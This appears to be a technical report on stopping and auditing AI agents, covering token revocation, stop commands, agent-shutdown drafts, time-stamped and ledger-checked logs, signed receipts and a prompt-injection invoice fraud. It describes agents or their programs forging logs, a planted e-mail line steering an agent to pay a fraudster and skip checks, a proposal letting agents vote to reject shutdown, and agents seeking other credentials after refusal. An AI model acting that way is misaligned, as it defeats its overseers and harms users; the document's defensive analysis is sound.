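The gap is widest between organisations. The 24-hour access token in the identity assertion grant's example would allow 172,800 calls. Alice's firm could notify the other company's authorization server, but only if the two had already set up a stream, and that server would then have to pass the change on to its own services. Each further company adds delay and another chance of failure. For now, the safest approach is to give tokens shorter lifetimes the further they travel from the user.

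### Removing access doesn't stop the program

Invoice-agent's program keeps running after it loses its token. It can still call the language model, send instructions to supplier-check and use Alice's mailbox, for which the e-mail service issued a separate token. A refused call might also lead the model to try another way to finish the task, such as using credentials that someone left unprotected, a risk NIST warns about.

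Revocation doesn't undo earlier actions either. If the payments service has already sent the €480, Alice has to ask for it back. If invoice-agent scheduled the payment for Friday and she disconnects it on Thursday, the payment may still go out, because the service checked the token when it accepted the order. A careful service would check again on Friday, or at least show Alice the scheduled orders when she disconnects the agent. A long download that began before she disconnected the agent may also finish.

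Killing the program ends the loop but leaves the tokens valid, so a thief or a second copy of invoice-agent can keep using them. The operator should therefore both stop the program and revoke the tokens. If someone has stolen a token, the operator should revoke it first. If the agent itself is misbehaving, it's better to stop the program first, so that it has no time to react to its requests being refused.

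If the operator kills invoice-agent after it sends a payment order but before it records the response, it may send the order again when it restarts. Only the order's unique number then prevents a second payment.

### What a stop command needs

An operator who runs invoice-agent on his own machines can end the process. If the agent runs elsewhere, or thousands of copies run in many places, he needs to send a stop message. The message should go to a supervisor, a separate program that starts and stops the agent. If the message were text in the model's context, the model might not follow it, and a fraudster could write a similar one in an e-mail.

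A command to the supervisor could be a signed JWT with these claims, which are an illustration and not part of any standard:

```
{"iss":"https://control.alicefirm.example",
 "aud":"spiffe://alicefirm.example/agents/invoice-agent",
 "iat":1796465400,
 "seq":58,
 "command":"suspend"}
```

The signature shows who sent the command, but the supervisor also needs a list of keys allowed to stop this agent. The time in iat shows how old the command is. The sequence number, seq, prevents replay because the supervisor ignores any command whose number isn't higher than the last one it carried out. This check also prevents an old "resume" from undoing a newer "suspend". The supervisor has to store the last number where it survives a restart.

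Freshness matters more for "resume" than for "suspend". Obeying a "suspend" that the network has delayed by ten minutes will usually do little harm, but a "resume" delayed that long may restart an agent after the reasons for restarting it have changed.

The operator also needs to know whether the stop command worked. Abak (2026), in *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*, separates five facts that people tend to conflate: someone decided to stop the agent, the command left the sender, the right recipient read it, the recipient applied it, and the agent stopped. None of these proves the next. For example, if a message queue accepts the command, that doesn't prove the supervisor received it.

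Under Abak's rules, the supervisor reports that it applied the command, refused it, found that the command had no effect, or can't tell. Even "applied" is only the supervisor's own account, so to confirm that invoice-agent stopped, the operator needs an outside observation, such as a report from the payments service that it received no calls from the agent between 10:11 and 10:16.

If an agent doesn't answer a command, either the command or the reply may have been lost. Abak forbids treating an unanswered safety command as delivered, and requires any report that claims to be complete to account for every command. If an operator sends a stop command to 1,000 copies of an agent and 970 confirm receipt, such a report must list the other 30 as unconfirmed, failed or otherwise unresolved. This is sensible because the copies that don't answer are the most likely to need attention.

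### Permission that lapses unless renewed

A stop command can't reach an agent that has lost its connection to the operator. The operator can instead give the agent permission for a short period, keep renewing it, and stop the agent by letting the permission expire.

| | Stop command | Lapsing permission |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop when the network works | The delivery time | Up to one renewal period |
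| The link to the operator fails | The agent keeps running | The agent stops when its permission runs out |
| The control server breaks down | Nothing happens to working agents | Every agent stops |
| An attacker blocks the control traffic | He can keep a bad agent running | He can stop a good one |

Which failure is worse depends on the task. If invoice-agent stops by mistake, the supplier gets paid a little late, so permission that lapses suits it. An agent that manages hospital equipment might do more harm by stopping suddenly, so it would need a safe reduced mode to fall back on.

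It also matters who enforces the limit. If invoice-agent's own program is supposed to exit when its permission runs out, a faulty or hijacked program may not do so. With a five-minute access token, the payments service enforces the expiry, and this requires only finished standards. Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation for the same reason. But the token's expiry only ends access to that service and does not stop the program.

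Aylward (2026), in *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)*, extends the idea to the whole agent. A protected component inside the agent reports to an outside authority, which returns a short-lived "liveness token" if everything seems in order. Services must refuse an agent whose token has expired. In the example schedule, chatbots check in every 24 hours and medium-risk agents, such as trading bots, check in every five minutes.

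The offline rules are much looser than this schedule. Low-risk agents may work offline indefinitely, and medium-risk ones may use saved approvals for an hour. A trading bot that misses its five-minute check-in could therefore keep operating for most of an hour wherever nobody checks its liveness token. High-risk agents must switch to a restricted mode after five minutes offline.

Aylward also lets high-risk agents reject a shutdown. If more than 75% of a fleet votes that a validly signed command is abnormal, the agents ignore it, enter restricted mode and alert human reviewers. This is meant to protect against an attacker who takes over the authority and tries to shut down, for example, a hospital. But agents that run the same model may well share the fault that made the shutdown necessary, and would then vote the same way. The proposal already requires signatures from several regions for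 a fleet-wide shutdown, which seems a better defence because the agents have no vote.

### Is there a standard for stopping an agent?

No published IETF or OpenID standard appears to define a message that stops or pauses an agent's program. CAEP's eight types of notice all concern access, and cover changes to sessions, tokens, credentials, devices and risk levels. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for messages between agents, lets a client ask another agent to cancel a task, but the agent can reply that it can't cancel it, and the request doesn't end that agent's program.

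Several individual Internet-Drafts go further. The most explicit, *The Covenant* (Howlett, 2026), defines a signed command with three levels. "Suspend" pauses an agent and preserves its state, "Terminate" ends the session and cancels unsettled payments, and "Halt" stops everything immediately, without an orderly shutdown. A sender may target one agent or a whole fleet, but only agents under its own authority. The sample command has a timestamp and a signature but no unique number, and its expiry field is empty. A recipient that checked only those fields could obey an old command again.

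Hood (2026) proposes a protocol for agent traffic, AGTP, whose methods include SUSPEND. A companion draft adds TERMINATE, which ends a session between agents. Ending a session doesn't necessarily stop the programs on either side.

| Draft | What it offers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Howlett | Signed commands to suspend, terminate or halt | Individual draft, expires on 10 December |
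| Aylward | Signed shutdown, liveness tokens and restart permits | Individual draft; this version expired on 30 July |
| Hood | Methods to suspend work and end sessions | Individual drafts |
| Abak | Rules for evidence that a command arrived and worked | Individual draft, revised in September, expires on 8 March 2027 |

These drafts aren't compatible yet. Abak deliberately leaves the meaning of "stop" to other documents, and Howlett's "Terminate" and Aylward's "graceful shutdown" put an agent in different states. A company that implements one of these drafts now can expect it to work only with its own agents.

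Companies can buy proprietary controls in the meantime. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, offers an "Agent Kill Switch" in its gateway. An operator can use it to block a single request, a session, one copy of an agent or everything belonging to one customer. It can also cut the agent off from its language model, so the program has no way to determine its next step. The switch works only on traffic that goes through the gateway, so it won't stop invoice-agent from reaching the model or the payments service by another route.

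## Time-stamps and records of what an agent did

After Alice has stopped invoice-agent, she may still need to find out what it did, for instance if the supplier says the €480 never arrived. The main evidence is usually the operator's log. Kasselman and colleagues list fields that such a log must contain, but the operator can enter false values or edit them later. A recording of the TLS traffic can't prove what happened either, because both ends have the keys to forge it.

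An operator can make later edits to its log detectable by giving outsiders a hash of the log. The hash doesn't help detect a log that was false from the start, which is a harder problem.

### Dating a record by its hash

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to time-stamp a digital document*, looked for a way to date digital files, which anyone can edit without leaving a trace. The user sends a time-stamping service only the file's hash, so the contents stay private. A service that merely signed the hash and the date could still sign a false date to help a customer. Haber and Stornetta wanted to make false dating infeasible even for a dishonest service.

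In one of the two methods, the service includes a hash of the previous certificate in each new one. To insert a backdated certificate, it would have to change every certificate it has issued since that date, and its other customers already hold those. In the other method, the file's hash determines a random set of other users who each sign the date, so the user can't choose friends as witnesses.

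The Time-Stamp Protocol is simpler than either method. It doesn't require links between tokens, so it relies more heavily on the authority's honesty.

### A request and its reply

Suppose invoice-agent's program sends the payment order at 10:01 and writes a record of the order and the payments service's answer. It then gets a time-stamp token as follows:

1. The program computes the record's SHA-256 hash.
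2. It sends the authority the hash, the name of the hash function and preferably a nonce, here a large random number.
3. The authority checks that it accepts the hash function and that the hash has the right length. It must not examine the hash in any other way.
4. The authority adds the time and signs the token with a key that it uses only for time-stamps.
5. The program checks the reply and stores the token with the record.

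Adams and colleagues define these main fields for the token:

| Field | Meaning | Value for Alice's payment |
|---|---|---|
| policy | The rules the authority followed | The authority's standard policy |
| messageImprint | The hash function and the hash | SHA-256, 9c41… |
| serialNumber | A number unique among this authority's tokens | 884213 |
| genTime | When the authority created the token | 10:01:03 UTC on 5 December 2026 |
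| accuracy | How far genTime may be from the true time | 1 second |
| ordering | Whether genTime alone puts this authority's tokens in order | False |
| nonce | The number from the request | The same number |

In step 5, the program checks the signature, the authority's certificate, the hash and the nonce. The nonce stops an attacker from passing off an old reply for the same hash as a new one. The program should also check that nobody has revoked the authority's certificate and that the policy suits its purpose. An auditor who receives the record months later hashes it again, compares the result with the hash in the token and checks the authority's signature.

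A time-stamp token must not identify who requested it, so it shows only that someone had the hash. The operator must also sign the record to show who wrote it.

### What the date proves

The token proves that the record existed by about 10:01:03, but not when the operator wrote it, which could have been weeks earlier, or whether the payment took place. The authority receives only the record's hash, so it would stamp the hash of a false record too.

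The program can show that a record was made after a certain time by including a value that nobody could have predicted before then, such as the signature from an earlier time-stamp token. The record must then date from between that token and the one that time-stamps it.

Time-stamps are particularly useful for agents with short-lived certificates. If invoice-agent signs a payment order in December with a key whose certificate lasts an hour, the certificate will have expired long before an auditor checks the order in March. A time-stamp token for the signature proves that the signature existed while the certificate was valid. The auditor also has to confirm that the issuing authority hadn't revoked the certificate by the time in the token, so the operator should keep the certificate and that day's revocation records.

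### Two actions in quick succession

Suppose one token has the time t₁ and accuracy a₁, and a later one has t₂ and a₂. Unless the authority guarantees the order of its tokens, an auditor can be sure of the order only if

t₂ − t₁ > a₁ + a₂

For example, Alice's decision to disconnect invoice-agent has a time-stamp token for 10:10:00.0, and a payment order has one for 10:10:01.5. Both times are accurate to within one second. The authority may have created the first token as late as 10:10:01.0 and the second as early as 10:10:00.5, so the auditor can't tell which came first. The times would have to be more than 2 seconds apart to establish the order.

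If an agent makes two calls a second and stamps each one immediately, the auditor can be sure of the order of two calls only if they are at least five places apart. An authority can avoid the problem by setting the ordering field to true, which guarantees that its own tokens can always be ordered by genTime. This doesn't help when Alice's authorization server and invoice-agent's operator use different authorities. The guarantee also covers only the order in which the authority created the tokens, which may differ from the order of the calls because a program can delay a request.

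For calls within one log, sequence numbers are a better solution. They still depend on the program to number the calls honestly.

### Renewing old tokens

A time-stamp token is reliable only while its cryptography remains secure. The 2001 protocol by Adams and colleagues uses MD5 and SHA-1 as examples of hash functions, and researchers have since found pairs of different files that share a hash under each function. A dishonest operator could prepare two such files, one showing €480 and the other €4,800, have the shared hash stamped, and later produce whichever file suited him. RFC 5816 updates the protocol so that tokens can identify the authority's certificate without relying on SHA-1.

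Before an algorithm becomes unsafe, the operator should get a new time-stamp token that covers the old one. The new token proves that the old one existed before anyone could have forged it. If the weakness is in the hash function, the operator has to hash the record again with a better function, so keeping only the old hash isn't enough. The move to post-quantum signatures will require the same kind of renewal.

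A stolen authority key is worse, because the thief can create tokens with any date. Adams and colleagues say that nobody can then trust any token signed with that key, including old ones. The authority's records may help separate genuine tokens from forged ones. For important records, it's safer to get tokens from two authorities at the start.

### Chaining the log

An agent that makes thousands of calls doesn't need a token for each. Its program can link the records in a hash chain, where each hash covers a record and the hash before it:

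hᵢ = H(rᵢ || hᵢ₋₁)

Changing record 5 changes h₅ and every later hash. A single token for the latest hash therefore covers the whole log up to that point.

Without outside tokens, the chain gives little protection against the operator. He can change €4,800 to €480 in record 5 and recompute all the later hashes in moments, and the new chain will be perfectly consistent. He can also cut records off the end. If an outside authority has stamped the chain, he can safely rewrite only the records since the last token. For an agent that makes two calls a second, that means:

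| Time between outside tokens | Records the operator can still rewrite |
|---|---|
| One day | Up to 172,800 |
| One hour | Up to 7,200 |
| One minute | Up to 120 |
| Ten seconds | Up to 20 |

Frequent stamping uses few resources, since each request contains only a hash. Brömme (2026) points out in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* that stamping more often also reveals more about when an agent is active, and that an operator can still delay stamping or stamp only harmless records.

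An operator can also prepare two chains, one honest and one flattering, and have both stamped every minute. The authority can't detect this, because it receives only hashes and the tokens don't name the requester. The operator can later show a court whichever chain he prefers. Frequent tokens force him to plan the deception ahead, but they don't prevent it.

### Merkle trees and transparency logs

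To prove that one record belongs to a long chain, the operator has to supply every later record too, so that the auditor can recompute the chain up to the stamped hash. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The program hashes the records, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. With eight records, the proof for record 8 consists of three hashes: h₇, the combined hash for records 5 and 6, and the combined hash for records 1 to 4. The auditor computes h₈ from the record and checks that

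root = H(h₁₋₄ || H(h₅₋₆ || H(h₇ || h₈)))

Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof. For a million records, the proof needs about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly over a million. With SHA-256, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

A transparency log is a growing Merkle tree that a separate organisation maintains. The organisation signs the root and can supply two kinds of proof. An inclusion proof, like the one above, shows that a record is in the log. A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log contains everything in the older one, in the same order. The best-known use of such logs is Certificate Transparency, which lets website owners find certificates that an authority has mistakenly issued for their domain names.

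A dishonest log operator could still show Alice one tree and the court another, with valid proofs for both. To detect this, outsiders have to compare the signed roots they have received. Some operators also have independent witnesses sign each root, which makes it hard to maintain two versions.

A transparency log also makes the two-chain trick riskier. If the operator has to register every record under their own name, anyone who reads the whole log can find both chains.

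### False records with valid hashes

None of this helps if the program writes something false in the first place. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well someone who wasn't present can check an agent's record.

A language model searched the source code of 16 open-source agent frameworks, mostly for coding agents, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. It looked for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it, and had to quote the relevant lines of code. It found no such record in any of them, though three had an append-only log that only the framework writes. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave partial credit on the other. No person rechecked these particular verdicts, and the sample left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

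The researchers then added a hash chain to the coding agent aider and made the program write false logs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as designed, because nobody had changed the false records after the program wrote them.

A record can also mislead by accident. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sends three, the program rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of tests, this and a similar fault affected 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs, and nothing in those logs showed that anything was missing.

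### Can a careful reader notice?

The researchers made one change to each of 115 records, either removing an item, rewriting an item, or adding an event that never happened. They gave the originals and the altered copies to three language models in separate sessions, and 20 people judged the copies too.

| Reader | Altered records judged altered | Original records judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
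| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but only because it flagged logs indiscriminately. The researchers deliberately made the changes hard to spot, so cruder forgeries might be easier to detect. The same models correctly identified what had gone wrong in a run 74% to 91% of the time, so a convincing explanation of a failure doesn't mean that the model has checked the log for alterations. A better model might notice more inconsistencies, but that wouldn't help it detect a false record that is consistent.

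### Comparing the log with a second one

Dai and colleagues got much better results by keeping a second record, which they call a ledger, outside the agent's program. One part contains every message between the program and the model, and the other contains the processes the program starts and the files it changes. A hash chain links the entries, and a public service time-stamps the latest one.

They then compared the ledger with the agent's log. Anything that appears only in the ledger is an omission from the log, and anything that appears only in the log is an addition or a rewrite. The comparison uses fixed rules for each log format, so it doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

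The main test consisted of 84 runs of three coding agents with GPT-5.5, with all the rules fixed before the first run. The checks found 29 of 30 omissions, all 19 additions and 16 of 17 rewrites, or 64 of 66 alterations. The check for additions and rewrites raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs. The check for omissions flagged 15 of those logs, all from SWE-agent, which had in fact dropped calls.

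| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged for additions or rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more agents, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| Five agents, some exemptions added later | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |

The result in the last row is weaker than it looks, because the check would have flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs if it had used only the exemptions named in advance.

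The researchers also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to write false log entries that would pass the checks. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log succeeded, because the check tested only whether the ledger contained that sentence. Letting each ledger entry account for only one log entry stopped these copies, but the stricter check wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one agent.

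In the hardest case, the program changed the output of a failed software test to a pass before the model received it, so the record of messages contained the same false result as the program's log. The other half of the ledger still had the test's exit code, a number that shows whether a process succeeded. The exit code exposed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

### What the ledger would miss in Alice's case

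These are strong results, but the experiments covered only coding agents on 14 tasks of up to seven minutes each. The ledger also had gaps. For example, a program never sends the last tool result of a run back to the model, so if the program changes that result, the ledger can compare it only with the exit code.

A payment takes place at the payments service, so it has no exit code on the operator's machine. The ledger could show that the model's output specified a payment of €480. But if invoice-agent's program sent an order for €4,800 and showed the model a false confirmation, the record of messages would look normal. To detect this, the operator would have to log the actual request to the payments service, outside the program's control.

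The study also assumes that whoever runs the ledger is honest. In Alice's dispute, the operator she suspects may be the one running it. The company that runs the model can provide some independent evidence. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the main test, and every one matched the ledger exactly. Such copies show what the model received and returned, but not what the payments service did.

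### A receipt from the payments service

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service which receives an agent's request should sign the record. Neither invoice-agent nor its operator has the payments service's key, so they can't forge its receipts. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the payment would go like this:

1. Invoice-agent sends its order with a signed token that contains Alice's public encryption key.
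2. The payments service checks the token and carries out or refuses the order.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the answer.
4. It encrypts the receipt with Alice's key and signs it with its own.
5. It sends the receipt to a public transparency log, which returns an inclusion proof.

Alice can later search the log, check the proof and the signature, and decrypt the receipt. The token's signature prevents invoice-agent from replacing her encryption key with someone else's. The receipt contains only a hash of the order, so she also needs a copy of the order to confirm that it was for €480.

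In tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Each receipt was 467 bytes. Figuera used a simulated log and didn't measure network delays, but a service can submit the receipt after answering the agent, so the agent needn't wait.

Someone who steals the payments service's key can write a receipt with a false date but can't change the time at which the log adds it. Figuera therefore uses the log's time to decide whether the receipt came before the key was revoked.

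Finding all the receipts is harder. Alice looks them up by the hash of the token that invoice-agent used. An agent that works around the clock and renews its token every five minutes uses 288 tokens a day, and the operator's program normally holds them. If the program doesn't give her one, she can't find its receipts this way. The log could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and each of the ten would pass every check. She could download the whole log and look for receipts that her key can decrypt, but that would take a lot of resources.

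The main obstacle is adoption. According to Figuera, no service issued these receipts in 2026, and most have no reason to start. A payments service probably has more reason to issue them, since a signed receipt could help it defend itself when a customer disputes a payment.

### SCITT

Logs need common formats so that auditors can use more than one of them. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is the IETF's architecture for putting signed statements in transparency logs. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), published in June as RFC 9943, defines it. SCITT was designed for statements about software, such as lists of components or results of security tests, but the log can accept other statements.

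An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and its registration policy, adds the statement to its log and returns a signed receipt with an inclusion proof. Anyone who has the service's public key can check the receipt offline. The service must put its registration policy in the log so that auditors can check whether it followed it.

Several Internet-Drafts adapt signed records to agents. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the agent's operator signs a record of each important action, such as a payment, and an independent custodian runs the log. The records form a hash chain with sequence numbers, and the custodian rejects a record if its number is out of order or if the operator captured it more than 300 seconds before submitting it. Each agent name has a single chain, so a thousand copies of an agent sharing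 the name invoice-agent would have to add their records one at a time. The April version of the draft was due to expire on 15 October.

Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, also uses a chain of signed records, but is unusually careful to state what they don't prove. The draft requires one agent to use the same key throughout a chain. An operator who signed with invoice-agent's hourly certificate key would have to start a new chain every hour, so a separate, longer-lasting key makes more sense. Toraman acknowledges that nobody has yet published a demonstration of registering these receipts with an outside log.

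*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines signed receipts that don't depend on SCITT. A proxy between an agent and an MCP server would typically sign each receipt to record whether it allowed or refused a tool call.

| Proposal | Who signs | Missing actions | Truth of the record | Alice's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figuera | The receiving service | No call means no receipt, and the log may hold receipts back | Depends on an honest service | No field for it |
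| Birkholz and colleagues | Any issuer | Issuers can choose what to register | Registration shows only who issued the statement | Left to the statement's content |
| Emirdag | The agent's operator | A gap in the numbers shows a lost record | Shows what the operator recorded, not whether it was correct | Optional references to signed evidence |
| Toraman | The party that issues the receipt | Gaps are visible, but a missing end needs an outside reference point | Explicitly not proved | The approver's name is only text from the issuer |
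| Farley | Usually the proxy's operator | Links between receipts are optional | The signer's own claim, unless an independent party signs the evidence | Can record that an action was held for approval |

### Actions that never reached the log

Emirdag is too optimistic in considering gaps in the sequence numbers to be evidence of suppression even when an attacker controls the software that captures the records. If the software drops record 58 after numbering it, the next record is number 59 and the gap is visible. But if it ignores a payment before giving it a number, the next action becomes number 58, and the custodian receives a chain with no gap and no record of the payment.

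An auditor therefore needs to know from somewhere else how many records to expect. Brömme expresses this as

C = M / N

N is the number of events that should have produced a record, and M is the number of those with a valid record. If the payments service reports three payments and invoice-agent's log has valid records of two, C is 0.67. The auditor must not take N from the agent's log, because a payment missing from the log would then be missing from both N and M, and C would be 1. Even an outside count covers only the services that supply it, so it misses payments made through any other service.

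### Did Alice approve it?

Even a complete record may not show whether a person approved a request. In Toraman's format, the operator can enter anyone's name as the approver. The signature on the receipt prevents later changes to that field, but it doesn't show that the named person saw the request. Toraman therefore specifies that software that checks a receipt must not treat the name as proof of prior approval.

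A signature on the exact order, made before the payment with a key registered to Alice, would be better evidence. It would still prove only that someone used her key, perhaps a colleague who had borrowed her phone.

A receipt can also seem to prove more about the result than it does. In Toraman's format, the value EXECUTED means the program sent the order or tried to. The payments service may have rejected it. A receipt from that service could show that it accepted the order, but the supplier's bank would have to confirm that the money arrived.

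### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help its provider and the organisation using it monitor how it works. The article sets minimum log contents, such as the times of use and the people who verified the results, only for remote biometric identification. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and the organisations using the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

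These duties don't apply to every agent, as Brömme also notes. An agent that assesses whether individuals are creditworthy would normally count as high-risk, but Invoice-agent, which pays a company's bills, probably wouldn't.

The duties also do not apply yet, because an amendment postponed their start from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

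Article 12 doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident. Emirdag summarises it as "tamper-resistant logging", but the article doesn't mention hashes, signatures, time-stamps or an independent custodian. Article 15 requires protection against outsiders who try to change how a system behaves. That could include protecting its logs, but the article isn't aimed at an operator who edits his own. An operator could therefore meet Article 12 with an ordinary log file he can rewrite. In many cases he could also delete it after six months, before a dispute like Alice's begins.

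## Permitted actions that the user did not want

Suppose invoice-agent's log is complete and accurate, and shows that the agent paid €480 to a fraudster. The planted line about a new bank account led the model to skip the call to supplier-check and give the payment tool the fraudster's account number.

### Every check passes

This payment goes through even if the payments service and the agent's operator use all the protections described so far.

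| Check | What it establishes | Why the fraud passes |
|---|---|---|
| TLS certificates | Both ends of the connection are genuine | The fraudster never touched the connection |
| Token signature, audience and expiry | The authorization server issued the token for this service | Invoice-agent uses its own token |
| Token lookup | Alice hasn't withdrawn her approval | She doesn't know about the fraud yet |
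| Scope | Invoice-agent may create payments | A payment to a fraudster is still a payment |
| Proof of possession | The sender holds the key tied to the token | Invoice-agent's program makes the proof as usual |
| Signature over the body | Nobody changed the order after invoice-agent signed it | The account number was already wrong |
| Unique order number | The order isn't a repeat | It is the first order for this bill |
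| Time-stamped log | Nobody has changed the record since | The record correctly shows the wrong account |

A signature on the e-mail would help if the fraudster had forged the sender's address, but not if he had broken into the supplier's mailbox, because the altered bill would then come from the supplier's real address.

### The confused deputy

In 1988 Norm Hardy, who designed operating systems, described a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder so that it could record usage statistics there. The same folder held the company's billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when one of them entered the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the records. The user had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

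Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. Invoice-agent is in much the same position, because the fraudster can't make payments from Alice's account but can supply an account number to a program that can. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, classifies prompt injection as a variant of this problem, in which untrusted text makes the agent use the user's authority. The review notes that an agent needs permission to read an inbox, which is also a source of hostile instructions.

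Hardy's remedy was to require whoever names a file to also supply the permission to write to it. The attack on the billing file would then fail, because the user had no permission to write to that file. This is hard to apply to an agent, because the model produces a single output from both Alice's request and the supplier's e-mail. Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping one record of who passed authority to whom and another of where each piece of content came from. The software that decides whether to allow a tool call would check both.

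In Alice's case, even perfect tracing wouldn't show whether the account number is correct. She asked the agent to take the payment details from the e-mail, so she would expect the number to come from there. Tracing can only show that it came from a source that outsiders can write to, which is a good reason to check it against another source.

### Why a scope can't describe the task

The scope "payments.create" is the same for every bill. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396) explains that scopes work for fixed requests, such as reading a user's profile, but can't specify a transfer of €45 to a particular merchant. A service could invent a scope like "payments.create.480.supplier-33", but it would need a new one for every bill, and other software couldn't interpret it.

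RFC 9396 adds a parameter called authorization_details, which holds a list of JSON objects. Each object has a type, and the type determines which other fields it may contain. A permission for Alice's bill could look like this, with the account number shortened:

```
{"type":"https://payments.example/supplier-payment",
 "locations":["https://api.payments.example/payments"],
 "actions":["initiate"],
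 "instructedAmount":{"currency":"EUR","amount":"480.00"},
 "creditorName":"Example Supplies",
 "creditorAccount":{"iban":"DE02...8603"},
 "max_payments":1}
```

Most of these fields follow the standard's own example of a bank transfer. The standard has no common field for the number of payments, so the payments service has defined max_payments itself, which the standard allows. Alice's approval then goes like this:

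1. Invoice-agent's program sends the object straight to the authorization server and gets back a short reference. If the object went through the browser instead, someone who controlled the browser could change it.
2. The server checks the type and the fields. It must refuse the request if it doesn't recognise one of them.
3. The program sends Alice's browser to the server with the reference. She sees the payee, the account and the amount, and approves.
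4. The server issues an access token. It puts the object in the token as a claim or supplies it when the payments service looks the token up.
5. The payments service compares the order with the object, and counts the payments made under this permission.

The count in step 5 has to cover the whole permission, because invoice-agent may be able to get a second token from the same approval.

A recipient normally ignores invented claims that it doesn't understand. Step 2 removes this weakness, but its rule applies only to the authorization server. A payments service that doesn't support the standard could still ignore the object, so the token shouldn't also contain the scope "payments.create", which would allow any payment. RFC 9396 recommends that each service use either scopes or authorization details, not both.

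Developers can also grant too much by accident. If one object lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos", the client gets all four combinations. A client that needs only to read contacts and write photos must send two objects. The standard also has no general way to decide whether one object is narrower than another, so a server that reduces an agent's authority at each delegation needs separate rules for each type of object.

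| What goes wrong | With "payments.create" | With the object above |
|---|---|---|
| A planted line changes the account after Alice approves | The fraudster gets €480 | The service refuses |
| The order is for €4,800 | The service pays it | The service refuses |
| The agent pays the bill again under a new order number | The supplier gets paid twice | The service refuses if it counts payments |
| A thief has both the token and its key | He can pay himself | He can only pay the supplier's bill |
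| The false account was in the bill when the program wrote the request | The fraudster gets €480 | The fraudster gets €480 unless Alice notices |
| A planted line makes the agent e-mail Alice's bank statements to a stranger | Not covered | Not covered |

### A false payee in the permission

The fraud against Alice belongs in the fifth row. Invoice-agent had to read the bill to find out whom to pay, so the line planted in the bill was in its context before anyone wrote the permission. The consent page shows Alice the account number, but comparing it with the bill won't reveal the fraud because the two match.

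It's safer to take the account number from somewhere the fraudster can't edit. If Alice has paid this supplier before, the program can request a payment to the saved payee "supplier-33" and leave out the account number. The authorization server then fills it in from its own records. RFC 9396 permits this if the type's definition does. When a supplier really changes banks, Alice has to update the saved payee herself, preferably after phoning the supplier on a number she already had. This is slower, and it doesn't help with new suppliers, who have no saved record.

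Many tasks also can't be limited to exact values. If Alice asks an agent to find a cheaper supplier and order paper, she can set a spending limit and perhaps a list of acceptable shops, but the agent can still make a bad purchase within those limits.

### Agentic JWT

Some proposals tie the token to the agent's configuration and task as well as to the transaction. Goswami (2025), in *Agentic JWT*, proposed one such design, and Goswami (2026), in *Secure Intent Protocol*, turned it into an individual Internet-Draft that expires on 29 December. It would work roughly like this for Alice's firm:

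1. An administrator registers invoice-agent's standing instructions, tools and settings. The authorization server computes their SHA-256 hash, which the draft calls the agent checksum.
2. The administrator registers a workflow with four steps: read the bill, check the supplier, get approval, pay.
3. When the model's output picks the payment tool, a library inside invoice-agent's program computes the hash again. It requests a token for the "pay" step and lists the steps already completed.
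4. The server refuses if the hash has changed, or if a required step or approval is missing from the list.
5. Otherwise it issues a five-minute token that contains the hash, the workflow, the current step and the agent's public key.

This would have made Alice's fraud harder. The planted line was an instruction to the agent to skip further checks, but the program couldn't have obtained a token to pay without the supplier check. But the server verifies only that the step is on the list, not what the supplier check found. The draft's token also has no field for the payee or the amount. The 2025 design had a field for task details, such as which software repository an agent was working on, that could have held the payee.

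The list of completed steps comes from invoice-agent's own program. That is acceptable against a planted instruction, which affects the model but not the library. It doesn't protect against an attacker who can run code inside the program, because he can list an approval that never happened. According to the draft's table of defences, the authorization server tracks the workflow, but in the validation procedure it reads the completed steps from the request.

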